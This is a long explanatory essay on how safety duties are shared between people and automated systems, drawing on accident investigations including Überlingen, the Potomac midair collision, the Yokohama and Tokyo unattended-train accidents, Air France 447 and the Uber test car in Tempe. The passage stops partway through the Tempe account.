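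British practice in 2025 and 2026 owes something to both men. Hundreds of half-barrier crossings remain, triggered by approaching trains and without signals to protect a vehicle on the rails. Under the Highway Code, drivers of large or slow vehicles must now telephone for permission to cross where signs instruct them to. At many other crossings, Network Rail, which runs the tracks, uses barriers that close the whole road and radar that scans the space between them, often with laser scanners to detect anything low on the ground. The signals clear only after the equipment has found the crossing empty. Elsewhere, a signaller makes the same check on a camera screen. As in the keepers' day, the road is closed before the train is allowed through, and drivers again have to wait longer.

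## Collision-avoidance devices, air traffic controllers and the Überlingen crash

Aviation authorities kept air traffic controllers when they added the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) to cockpits, whereas British Railways removed its attendant from the Hixon level crossing a few months after the barriers came into use. TCAS instructs pilots to climb or descend in the last half-minute before a possible collision, so a pilot can receive instructions from the device and a controller at the same time. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

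Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the collision from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the one TCAS computer that survived. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) also covers how TCAS works, the state of the control room and the rules for pilots and controllers when TCAS gives an instruction.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when it receives a coded signal. A TCAS unit sends these signals to nearby aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground. It calculates another aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna, and reads the height from the reply. It covers up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

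The computer then calculates when the two aircraft will be closest and whether they will be too close in altitude at that point. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about a fifth of a nautical mile per second, so they had about 49 seconds left when they were 9.9 nautical miles apart and 35 seconds when they were 7.1 nautical miles apart.

At cruising height, the first warning, a traffic advisory, comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice says "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol appears on a display. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet. If the conflict remains at 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb, climb" but never an instruction to turn. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should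 respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, the unit can call for 2,500, and the version in use in 2002 could also reverse an instruction.

### What the controller does

Controllers start work on a possible conflict much earlier than TCAS does. At the Zurich control centre, a printed strip for each flight was ready about 20 minutes before the aircraft arrived. One controller used the strips to plan, and warned a colleague at the radar screen if two aircraft would reach a crossing point too close together. The colleague could then change an aircraft's height or heading long before either crew had reason for concern. Controllers using radar normally had to keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart, so their job was to prevent the kind of situation in which TCAS gives an instruction. They also guided aircraft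 in to land, coordinated with neighbouring centres by telephone, and raised the alarm when a flight was in trouble.

The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did not let governments treat TCAS as a substitute for air traffic controllers. Governments could not consider how many aircraft carried the device when deciding whether an area needed controllers, and controllers had to treat aircraft with and without it alike. The controller formally kept every duty, although in practice the device now did part of his job in the last 35 seconds before a possible collision.

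### One controller in the control room

Germany had delegated the airspace over Überlingen to Switzerland, where the air traffic company Skyguide ran the Zurich centre. Two controllers worked the night shift, and managers had for years tolerated an informal arrangement in which one rested in a lounge when traffic thinned out. On 1 July the second controller left at about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), leaving the other to do the planning, the radar control and the supervisor's job. The assistant with him was not qualified to control aircraft.

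That night technicians were changing how the system divided up the airspace. At 21:13 they switched the radar to a fallback mode, which disabled the visual alert that normally warned of a conflict two minutes ahead. At 21:23, with the controller's consent, they switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system then developed a fault. A memorandum mentioned the fallback mode but not the loss of the visual alert or the telephone lines. Both controllers said they had not known about the written instructions. A manager was in the room to coordinate with the technicians, and a system manager had stayed on, but nobody had told the controller why they were there. He assumed that the system manager had gone home and that he now had to do that job too.

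Then a delayed Airbus appeared, bound for the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen. It was on a different radio frequency, so the controller had to roll his chair to a second desk to speak to its crew. Zurich's manual required controllers to give "unrestricted attention" to guiding an aircraft to its final approach. The Zurich controller also had to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and tried seven times without getting through.

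At 21:26 the controller had approved a request from a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots on board to climb to 36,000 feet. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona was already flying towards his airspace at that height. The flight strips for both aircraft showed that height, but neither marked the point where the routes would cross.

At 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision, a conflict alert went off at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there tried eleven times to ring Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

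### The last fifty seconds

| Seconds left | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory | "Traffic, traffic"; the crew have been discussing the Boeing on their display | |
| 43 | | | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Descend, descend"; the captain starts down two seconds later | The pilot starts down; in the same second, "climb, climb" | |
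| 33 | | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 32 | | | An audible conflict alert sounds, but nobody notices it |
| 29 | | The instructor acknowledges the repeated instruction | The controller repeats it, then gives the Boeing's position as ahead and to the right; it is on the left |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | | The controller does not hear the call |
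| 8 | | "Increase climb"; the copilot again says that it says climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Either the TCAS instructions or the controller's order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed only that one. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran simulations for the investigators and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instruction accurately. The controller's order came too late to preserve the required distance, but it had brought the Tupolev down about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed. If the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed about that far above the Tupolev. The two TCAS units had coordinated with each other, but neither had any input from the controller, and he could not see the instructions they were giving the pilots.

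The Tupolev's crew did not follow the TCAS advisory to climb, but their orders, manuals and training help explain why. When they heard the advisory, they had already begun to descend on the orders of a controller, who then repeated the instruction. Their operations manual ranked visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection against collisions, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. But the manufacturer's guide, available in Russian, required pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's clearance. One ICAO document stated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, while another preserved their "best judgement and full authority" to choose what to do. None of the crew had practised complete flights in a simulator during training. The copilot who twice read out the advisory to climb was sitting behind the pilots and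 had no official function on the flight.

The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It also named contradictory rules on TCAS and Zurich's night staffing as systemic causes, and these seem to explain the crash better. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

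### When the controller stops being responsible

Under the ICAO rule in force in 2002, once an aircraft left its clearance (the route and height the controller had approved) to comply with a resolution advisory, the controller "ceases to be responsible" for separating it from any other aircraft affected as a direct consequence.

The controller became responsible again once he acknowledged a report from the crew that they had returned to their clearance. If they reported that they were still returning to it, he became responsible only after he had acknowledged the report and given them a new clearance, and they had acknowledged that clearance.

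Pilots who deviated from a controller's instruction had to notify him of the deviation and its direction "as soon as practicable", and tell him when it had ended. After a pilot reported the manoeuvre, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path, but he should still pass on information about other traffic.

The rule makes sense, because a pilot with 35 seconds left needs one source of instructions. Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so a controller could not have managed the escape as well as the device could. But the controller stops being responsible as soon as the aircraft begins its escape manoeuvre, even if he doesn't know about it, and becomes responsible again only after he and the pilot have both spoken. He is forbidden to contradict the device only once the pilot reports, so until then he will reasonably go on giving instructions.

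At Überlingen the gap lasted 21 seconds, from when the Boeing's captain disconnected the autopilot until the crew made the call that the BFU transcribed as "Dilmun six hundred... TCAS-descent". The delay is understandable, because the captain was alone at the controls for the first part of it. During those seconds the controller repeated his order to the Tupolev. Under the rule's wording, his responsibility for keeping the two aircraft apart was ending at about that time, but he couldn't have known, and he missed the call when it came. Ryan and colleagues' list of ways a responsibility can fail includes the case where nobody tells the holder about it, and nobody had told the controller that his had ended.

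A quicker call from the Boeing might have helped, since a controller who knew that TCAS had told one aircraft to descend could infer that the other should climb. The Tupolev's crew knew that they had instructions from both TCAS and the controller, but they had no clear duty to report this. The 2002 rule required a report from pilots who departed from a controller's instruction, and the Tupolev's crew were following the controller's. Engineers had designed TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically, but the authorities had not yet activated the link.

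American guidance is now clear that pilots should follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, according to a board presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026). ICAO now agrees, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, an account on a pilot's own website. This rule would have resolved the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. The controller still needs to be told about the advisory.

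### Washington: a collision below the device's limits

A rule about which instruction to follow doesn't help when TCAS gives none. The software blocks climb and descend instructions within about 900 feet of the ground when an aircraft is descending, and 1,100 feet when it is climbing. A descending crew can still receive a traffic advisory, but below 400 feet it comes without the spoken warning. Engineers set these limits partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger instructions to aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders signal whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could prevent many of these false alarms, but nobody adjusted the limits.

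On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided less than 300 feet above the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, and its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the full sequence of events.

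Nearly two minutes before the collision, the tower controller told the helicopter crew about a jet south of them, circling to land on runway 33. The word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's recording. It was dark, and the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south. The instructor pilot in the helicopter replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation", meaning that his crew would keep clear of it by eye. The controller approved, which gave the helicopter crew the main duty of keeping the two aircraft apart.

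A conflict alert began in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. At about the same time, the jet's crew received a traffic advisory. They were at 448 feet, about half the height at which TCAS could have instructed them to climb, and the helicopter was about one nautical mile away. American guidance prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The crew could therefore only look for the other aircraft while hand-flying the final turn of a night approach.

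The spoken warning did not tell the pilots where to look. The display was of limited help because TCAS cannot measure bearing precisely enough to show which way another aircraft is heading. The controller never warned them about the helicopter, and they could not hear its crew because helicopters used a separate frequency.

The controller then instructed the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial words. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller again approved. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

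The NTSB found that the instructor had reported the traffic without positively identifying the jet. City lights lay behind the jet, and it appeared to move little because of the way the two aircraft were converging. The helicopter crew had asked for their duty and accepted it aloud, but were badly placed to carry it out. By Porter and colleagues' tests, this was almost the opposite of Hixon, where the duty was easy but unclear. The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system. An application on the crew's tablets could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact, but the pilots seldom watched the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not relay the sound.

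The tower had a problem similar to Zurich's. One controller was handling both helicopters and local aeroplane traffic in a busy period, and the NTSB concluded that the workload had degraded his performance. It attributed the accident mainly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route regularly, and relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Most of the Army pilots interviewed had wrongly assumed that staying at or below the route's published height would keep them clear of airliners. The helicopter was above that height, partly because the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood the errors their altimeters could have. The investigators also listed the limits of the collision-avoidance equipment as a contributing factor.

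### How much the device helps

The case for TCAS comes partly from collisions that happened without it. In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Three years later the FAA issued a rule requiring the device on large airliners. The collisions it has prevented since then are difficult to count, because investigators would need to know which close encounters would have become collisions without it. Researchers therefore simulate encounters.

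In FAA studies of this kind, the next generation of the technology, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and cut the number of alerts by 65 per cent. These figures do not measure how much safer TCAS is than no device at all. Existing units still issue instructions when no collision is likely, for example when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards another but its pilot intends to level off 1,000 feet below. The reduction in alerts matters because crews have less reason to trust a device that often gives them unnecessary instructions.

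The Überlingen simulations are more direct evidence that TCAS can prevent a collision, though only for one encounter and only if both crews comply. Eurocontrol also tested a software change that engineers had developed before the accident. With this change, TCAS would have reversed its first instruction. If the Boeing's crew had followed the new one, the aircraft would have passed safely even though the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

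The NTSB simulated the Washington accident using ACAS Xa with a lower cut-off height. The jet's crew would have received an instruction to avoid the helicopter, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 per cent. This is strong evidence about one accident but weaker evidence for lowering the cut-off everywhere, since that could give crews sudden instructions seconds before landing. The board asked the FAA to evaluate lower cut-offs and to require them only if they prove safe. It also wants ACAS Xa fitted to new and existing airliners. Engineers finished the standard for it in 2018, but when the board reported in January 2026, no aircraft was using it in service and the helicopter version was still in development.

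## Metro trains with no staff on board

The pilots at Überlingen and Washington could at least try to do what TCAS did not do. An unattended metro train has no staff on board. If it stops between stations, the passengers are much like people in a stuck lift, except that there may be hundreds of them and the way out may lead past an electrified rail.

The driver's remaining duties have to go to equipment, staff elsewhere or, in part, the passengers. In July 2024, Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, published *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety*, a supplement to its general principles that sets out how it expects operators to arrange this. At the time, Glasgow was upgrading its subway so that trains could run with no staff on board. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, but each train has a member of staff on board.

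### Five grades of automation

IEC 62267, the international standard for automated urban railways, divides the running of a train into twelve basic functions. It sorts railways into five grades according to which functions staff perform and which equipment performs.

| Grade | Name | What the equipment takes over | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | Control of the points | Everything else, as on a street tram |
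| 1 | Non-automated | Keeping the route safe and trains apart; some supervision of speed | Drive, watch the track, work the doors |
| 2 | Semi-automated | Keeping to a safe speed; normally also accelerating and braking | Watch the track, work the doors, check that it is safe to start |
| 3 | Driverless | Driving; preventing collisions with obstacles and people; on some lines, the doors | Monitor the train, put it into and out of service, handle emergencies |
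| 4 | Unattended | Doors, starting, monitoring, putting trains into and out of service | Handle emergencies from the control centre, unless the equipment does it |

(The regulator's copy of the standard's table leaves acceleration and braking with staff at grade 2, but on grade 2 trains the equipment usually does both.)

At grade 4, equipment performs eleven of the twelve functions. The twelfth covers diagnosing faults, detecting fire, smoke and derailment, and handling emergencies, including evacuation. The standard assigns it to the equipment "and/or staff" in the control centre, so a railway can reach the highest grade and still depend on people in an emergency, as long as they are not on the train. The function includes both detecting smoke, which a sensor can do, and getting frightened people out of a tunnel, so each operator has to decide which tasks to give to equipment and which to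 staff.

In the key, functions that staff perform are the "responsibility of operations staff", whereas the others are only "realised by technical system". This wording fits Porter and colleagues' argument that a machine can have tasks but not duties. It leaves open who is accountable for the eleven functions after the staff have left the train.

### What a driver did by being there

The Office of Rail and Road asks operators to consider what drivers did just by being present, including noticing track defects, failing infrastructure and severe weather, and responding to how people behave. It suggests using detectors on trains and cameras at safety-critical places instead. These cover less than a driver does, because somebody must decide beforehand which places are critical and what the detectors should look for. A driver could report a leaning wall or a fight on the platform that nobody had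 anticipated.

Several other requirements replace things that drivers do almost without thinking. A driver can feel a derailment or wheels sliding on a wet rail. An unattended train must detect a derailment, brake and alert the controllers so that other trains can stop, and the system must warn the controllers of slippery rails. A driver who walks through the train at a terminus finds any passenger who has fallen asleep. The regulator requires a thorough check for passengers before an unattended train leaves for the depot, but doesn't specify who or what should make it.

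The train must also detect obstacles ahead where safety requires it and the technology makes it reasonably practicable, and its detection range must increase with speed. When the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), consulted on a draft in 2022, one reviewer at RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, knew of no on-board system that detected an obstacle before hitting it (*Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*). Drivers often cannot stop in time either, as the Hixon express showed, so a detector could match them without being perfect.

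The first driver of the day also checks whether the line is fit to use. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the regulator wants a train to cover the whole line before passengers return, to check that it is clear of obstacles and fit for service. After repairs that closed part of a line, a train without passengers must first run through that part. An unattended train may make these runs if it is empty and goes slowly enough to stop short of anything it detects. This is a good test for obstacles such as a forgotten ladder, but it seems a weaker test for damage such as a cracked tunnel lining, which a person in the cab might see.

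### A stalled train and a report of smoke

Suppose an unattended train loses power in a tunnel and a passenger smells smoke. The train is in its safe state, but its passengers may still be in danger. On a crewed train, the driver would call the control room, talk to the passengers, look for the source of the smoke and, if necessary, lead people out. The regulator's principles divide these tasks among equipment, controllers and staff who have yet to reach the train.

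The controllers may learn of the smoke from the train's fire alarm, its automatic fault reports or a passenger who uses the emergency alarm. Normally, if a passenger used the alarm between stations, the train would keep moving and the controllers would direct it to the next suitable stopping place, where emergency services could reach it, but this train cannot get there.

The alarm must immediately bring up the relevant camera picture on the controller's screen. The controller can then see who is in the carriage and whether anyone has collapsed, but cannot smell what is burning or feel whether a panel is hot, and thick smoke will hide the carriage from the camera.

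He must also be able to speak to every carriage, and passengers must be able to call him from each one, including from the wheelchair spaces. This equipment must keep working after a power failure for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last. If it breaks down in any carriage, the train must report the fault automatically. Another RSSB reviewer warned that passengers with nobody on board to reassure them might panic and get out by themselves, so what he tells them matters.

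If passengers force a door, sensors must alert the controllers so that other trains can stop, and the system must discharge the electrical supply. If passengers stay on board, the operator's plan must allow the controller either to let the train "limp home" or to make the train and track safe for staff to approach. This choice is harder because the train may need power to move, but the controller must switch that power off before staff can approach safely. Reaching a station is usually best in a fire, but restoring power without knowing what is wrong can make matters worse.

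An earthquake struck Tokyo at 22:41 on 7 October 2021, and a dispatcher for the Nippori-Toneri Liner, an unattended line that runs on viaducts, pressed a button to stop every moving train. Earthquake sensors had already cut the power. One train had been travelling at 49 km/h with 29 passengers and came to rest with its front wheels off the concrete track. Eight people were injured. Ishida and Ogawa (2024), in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake*, describe the investigation by the Japan Transport Safety Board, where both work.

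About ten minutes later, the dispatcher had the power restored so that he could move the train to a station by remote control. He did not know that it had derailed. Sparks flew from the power rails, and smoke entered the carriages. A passenger reported this on the emergency phone, said somebody was bleeding from the head, and asked the dispatcher to move the train to the next station, as he had been trying to do. The board recommended keeping the power off after a strong earthquake until staff have checked the trains and the line. It also considered cameras in the carriages desirable.

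A driver would very probably have known that the train was off its track, and could have said so before anyone restored the power. The controller in the tunnel example would have cameras, but a view of the carriages doesn't show the wheels, so the British requirement for derailment detection is more useful than cameras in this case.

If the stalled train cannot move, people have to get out. The operator must already have an evacuation plan that includes timings, works anywhere on the system and avoids leaving passengers on a stationary train for long. The emergency doors should normally open on the less dangerous side, and only after the train has been secured against moving by itself. ASLEF, the train drivers' union, complained in 2022 that the draft did not explain how staff would get to a train in a tunnel. The final text leaves this to the operator's plan and sets no maximum time.

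Once the passengers are out, a qualified person can drive the train at limited speed from a console on board, or from the control room if they have a clear view of the track. A recovery train can also fetch the stranded train. One RSSB reviewer noted that the person at the console would seldom drive like this and would have to keep up both the skill and a knowledge of the route. This is Bainbridge's problem of decaying skill again, made harder because the person who takes over was somewhere else when the trouble began.

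Before service resumes, an authorised person must record the suspected cause of some stoppages, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. This applies after an obstacle detector has stopped a train, doors have repeatedly failed to close, or passengers have opened a door without permission. If there is a known fire in the tunnel, no other unattended train may enter until an authorised person has recorded that it can pass safely. After an ordinary stall, the train's control system must confirm that it is safe to move. If it cannot, the operator treats the train as failed and starts the recovery procedure. ASLEF had found this instruction missing from the draft.

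ASLEF also wanted the authorised person to inspect the train physically, because cameras have blind spots. The Office of Rail and Road requires the person to be competent but not to be present, so a controller can apparently sign from a desk. Even so, the written record is a good safeguard, because it gives one named person the duty, which nobody had at Hixon, of making sure the line is safe before the next train comes.

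### More work in the control room

Most of these steps end with a controller. In its response to the draft, ASLEF worried about the pressure on people who would have to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess faults, perhaps all at once. Zurich and Washington had similar problems with one controller doing several jobs.

There is little evidence on railway controllers, and the most recent comes from partial automation. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) describe a Dutch simulation in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, written for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. The simulation covered main-line trains at grade 2, with drivers still in their cabs. The participants were thirteen traffic controllers, who set routes; six network controllers, who reschedule trains; and seven drivers. Each team worked through a set of delays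 and a larger disruption, first with today's trains and then with every train automated, and rated their workload from one to seven.

In the delay scenario, the traffic controllers' average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 with automated trains, and the network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. In the disruption, the difference was not statistically significant. Dutch traffic controllers currently absorb small delays locally without changing the timetable. The automated trains followed the planned times exactly, so network controllers had to replan the trains' paths after each delay. Automation in the cab therefore changed the work of controllers miles away, much as Dekker and Woods would have expected.

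The sample was small, and the simulator had technical faults. It also could not reproduce an emergency, so the study provides little evidence about a controller dealing with a smoke-filled train. Participants always met the automated trains second, in scenarios they had already seen, and said this made the work easier, so the true increase could be larger. But some of the extra load may have come from unfamiliar equipment and unfinished software. In a separate, literature-based part of the report, Dressler and colleagues expect control-room work to change little between grade 2 and grade 4, though they allow for occasional remote driving, and they may well be right about ordinary days.

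The drivers in the simulation raised a different objection. They wanted their display to show what the automation was about to do, such as when it would brake, because they would still be responsible for the train and might take the blame for its errors. Drivers in that position could become what Ryan and colleagues call a liability sink.

### Osaka and Yokohama

Osaka's New Tram ran with staff on board for its first ten years, then began running without them in October 1991. According to the railway website Japan Trains Live, a train failed to stop at the Suminoekōen terminus on 5 October 1993 and ran into the structure at the end of the line, injuring 215 people. The operator closed the line for more than six weeks and reopened it on 19 November with trains that were only partly automatic and had crew on board.

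The failure on Yokohama's Seaside Line is better documented. At 20:14:57 on 1 June 2019, an unattended train with 25 passengers set off from the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It reached 25 km/h in eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) records that 17 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

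The cause was a worn cable that carried the command for the motors to run outbound. A separate cable carried the inbound command. The outbound cable had probably been touching a steel edge inside an equipment compartment since the train was built, and vibration slowly wore through its insulation. The cable failed earlier that evening during an outbound trip, but the train finished the trip and came back inbound using the other cable. At Shin-Sugita, the outbound command never reached the motors, and their controller had kept the last direction, inbound, in its memory. The ground equipment received its confirmation through a third cable, which was working, so it registered the train as set for outbound and sent the order to depart.

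Investigators noted that on a crewed train, the crew make an emergency stop if something goes wrong. On an unattended train the system has to detect the problem, but this one had no function that could detect such a reversal. Its designers had largely followed the specifications of ordinary trains and had not studied closely enough how crewed and unattended trains differ. The Japan Transport Safety Board also found it unclear which organisation was in charge of making the train's parts work together, a responsibility that, in Ryan and colleagues' terms, nobody had assigned.

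A driver would probably have prevented the crash. The train travelled about 25 metres before it hit the buffer. A rough calculation from its recorded speed suggests that, four seconds after starting, it was moving at about 12 km/h and had 18 metres left, ample room to stop. The driver would only have had to see from the platform that the train was moving in the wrong direction. Rule books don't need to list this check as a separate duty, which may be why nobody thought to design the equipment to do it.

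The two dispatchers had no warning before the train left. They saw that its emergency brake had come on, and then heard from a passenger using the call button and from station staff. They saw the train against the buffer only when they looked at the camera pictures, and then stopped every other train on the line. Station staff boarded three minutes after the crash, and rescuers had all the injured out by 20:56. The passengers were lucky that the crash happened at a station with staff. Even there, there were too few employees to take down the names of everyone hurt, and the company later printed cards so that injured passengers could get in touch.

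The Japan Times (2019) reported that service resumed three days after the crash with drivers in control. The transport minister, Keiichi Ishii, said that driverless running would return only after the company had found the cause and acted to prevent a repeat. The company changed the circuits so that the motors will not run without a direction command, and the emergency brake now comes on if the train moves without one. Service could resume so quickly partly because the company still had trains that could be driven manually and people who could drive them, a fallback that railways lose if they give up both.

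### Showing that a train is "at least as good"

The central test set by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, is that the whole system must achieve an outcome "at least as good" as one with human drivers and controllers. The regulator expects the same standard wherever a technical system replaces a human function, and for whatever replaces the driver's presence, so an operator cannot offset slower evacuations with fewer collisions. Its most specific requirement is that the evacuation plan must be at least as effective as having staff on the train. An operator must assess the risks function by function, but the regulator's principles do not prescribe a method for comparing the system with a driver.

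One way to judge the safety of unattended metros is to compare their accident records with those of crewed lines. Unattended metros have run for more than 40 years. *Automated metros*, a web page by the international public transport association UITP, counts 80 fully automated lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020, with over 1,350 kilometres of track, up from 62 lines three years earlier. UITP claims that these lines carry millions of passengers a day safely and reliably, prevent human error and offer more capacity and flexibility. The claim about flexibility is plausible, since a railway can add a train at short notice without finding a driver. However, UITP promotes public transport, and its page gives no accident rates for lines with and without drivers. A comparison would also have to account for the fact that many unattended lines are new and have platform doors, which would make a crewed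 line safer too.

Even a good accident record would be weak evidence about rare emergencies. If crewed trains had one fatal fire in every 100 million kilometres, unattended trains would have to run about 300 million kilometres without one before a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that their rate was no higher.

Engineers can instead list everything that might go wrong and check that something deals with each hazard. After the Yokohama crash, the company did this for its trains and found no problems beyond those it had already fixed. The method is worth using, but it covers only the hazards that somebody lists. Before the crash, nobody had listed a train setting off backwards while its equipment reported the right direction.

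Timed drills would provide better evidence about evacuation. An operator could stall a train at the worst point in a tunnel, late at night with the usual number of staff on duty, time the evacuation, and compare it with the same drill on a crewed train. Volunteers who know the drill's smoke is harmless will behave better than real passengers, but the comparison would at least show how long people would wait for help.

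Many passengers seem to want somebody on board in case something goes wrong. In a survey of 519 Europeans, Dressler and colleagues found that 47 per cent preferred grade 3 and 36 per cent grade 2, while only 7 per cent chose fully unattended trains. The respondents came from social media and a paid panel, and their preferences are not evidence about safety. But earlier studies that the report reviews found that people feared being left alone during an assault or a sudden illness, and avoiding collisions does not remove that fear. Unattended metros have run long enough to make a reasonable case for them in normal running. It is much less certain that they look after people as well as crewed trains do when something goes wrong, and each operator would have to demonstrate this on its own line.

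## Taking over at short notice in Air France 447 and the Tempe test car

Unlike unattended metros, airlines and the companies that test self-driving cars have kept a person at the controls who can take over. The lorry driver at Hixon did not know he was the fallback, but this person normally does. It is doubtful, though, whether anyone can take over well after a long spell with little to do. In 2009 the pilots of an Air France airliner took the controls at once but crashed an aircraft that was still flyable. In 2018 a test driver in Tempe, Arizona, took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before her car hit a pedestrian.

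### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down. After the flight recorders were recovered, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, could time most of the crew's actions to the second.

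At about 02:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and the other copilot monitored from the left. Their Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. They expected some turbulence and had turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched to alternate law, a mode that does not prevent a stall (the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The pilots had no time to prepare to fly an aircraft that was easier to stall than usual.

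The flying pilot said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected with large sideways movements of the stick. He also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague saw that they had lost their speed readings and read out the warning messages in no clear order. The colleague also noticed that they were climbing and asked the flying pilot several times to go down, which worked for a while. By 02:10:49 the nose was only about six degrees up and the roll was under control. The left-hand speed display was working again after 29 seconds of false readings.

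At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The crew set full thrust and the flying pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

At about that moment the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them, which silenced the warning. When the flying pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning resumed. Bainbridge had wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one did nearly the opposite. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit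 the sea at 02:14:28.

The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds, but the first 46 seconds mattered most because the aircraft was not yet in a sustained stall. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and thrust, which give a safe speed even when the pilots can't measure it. The aircraft had been cruising steadily, so the pilots needed to change very little. The BEA found that they never connected the loss of airspeed readings with this procedure.

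The monitoring copilot had 6,547 flying hours, 4,479 of them on the type. But in the previous six months he had flown 204 hours with only 11 take-offs and nine landings, the parts of a flight that airline pilots usually fly by hand. An interim report in July 2011 noted that neither copilot had received high-altitude training in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but he was out of the cockpit when the airspeed readings failed.

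Airbus and Air France had already recognised the problem with the probes, and the airline began replacing them two days before the accident. AVweb reports that the European regulator had studied earlier icing events and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to make the change compulsory. That decision left pilots as the main protection against a known fault. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, the airline had stated the duty to take over clearly enough but had not given the two copilots the training to perform it.

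### Six seconds in Tempe

The car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software did all the driving on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. The operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet.

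Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap and travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

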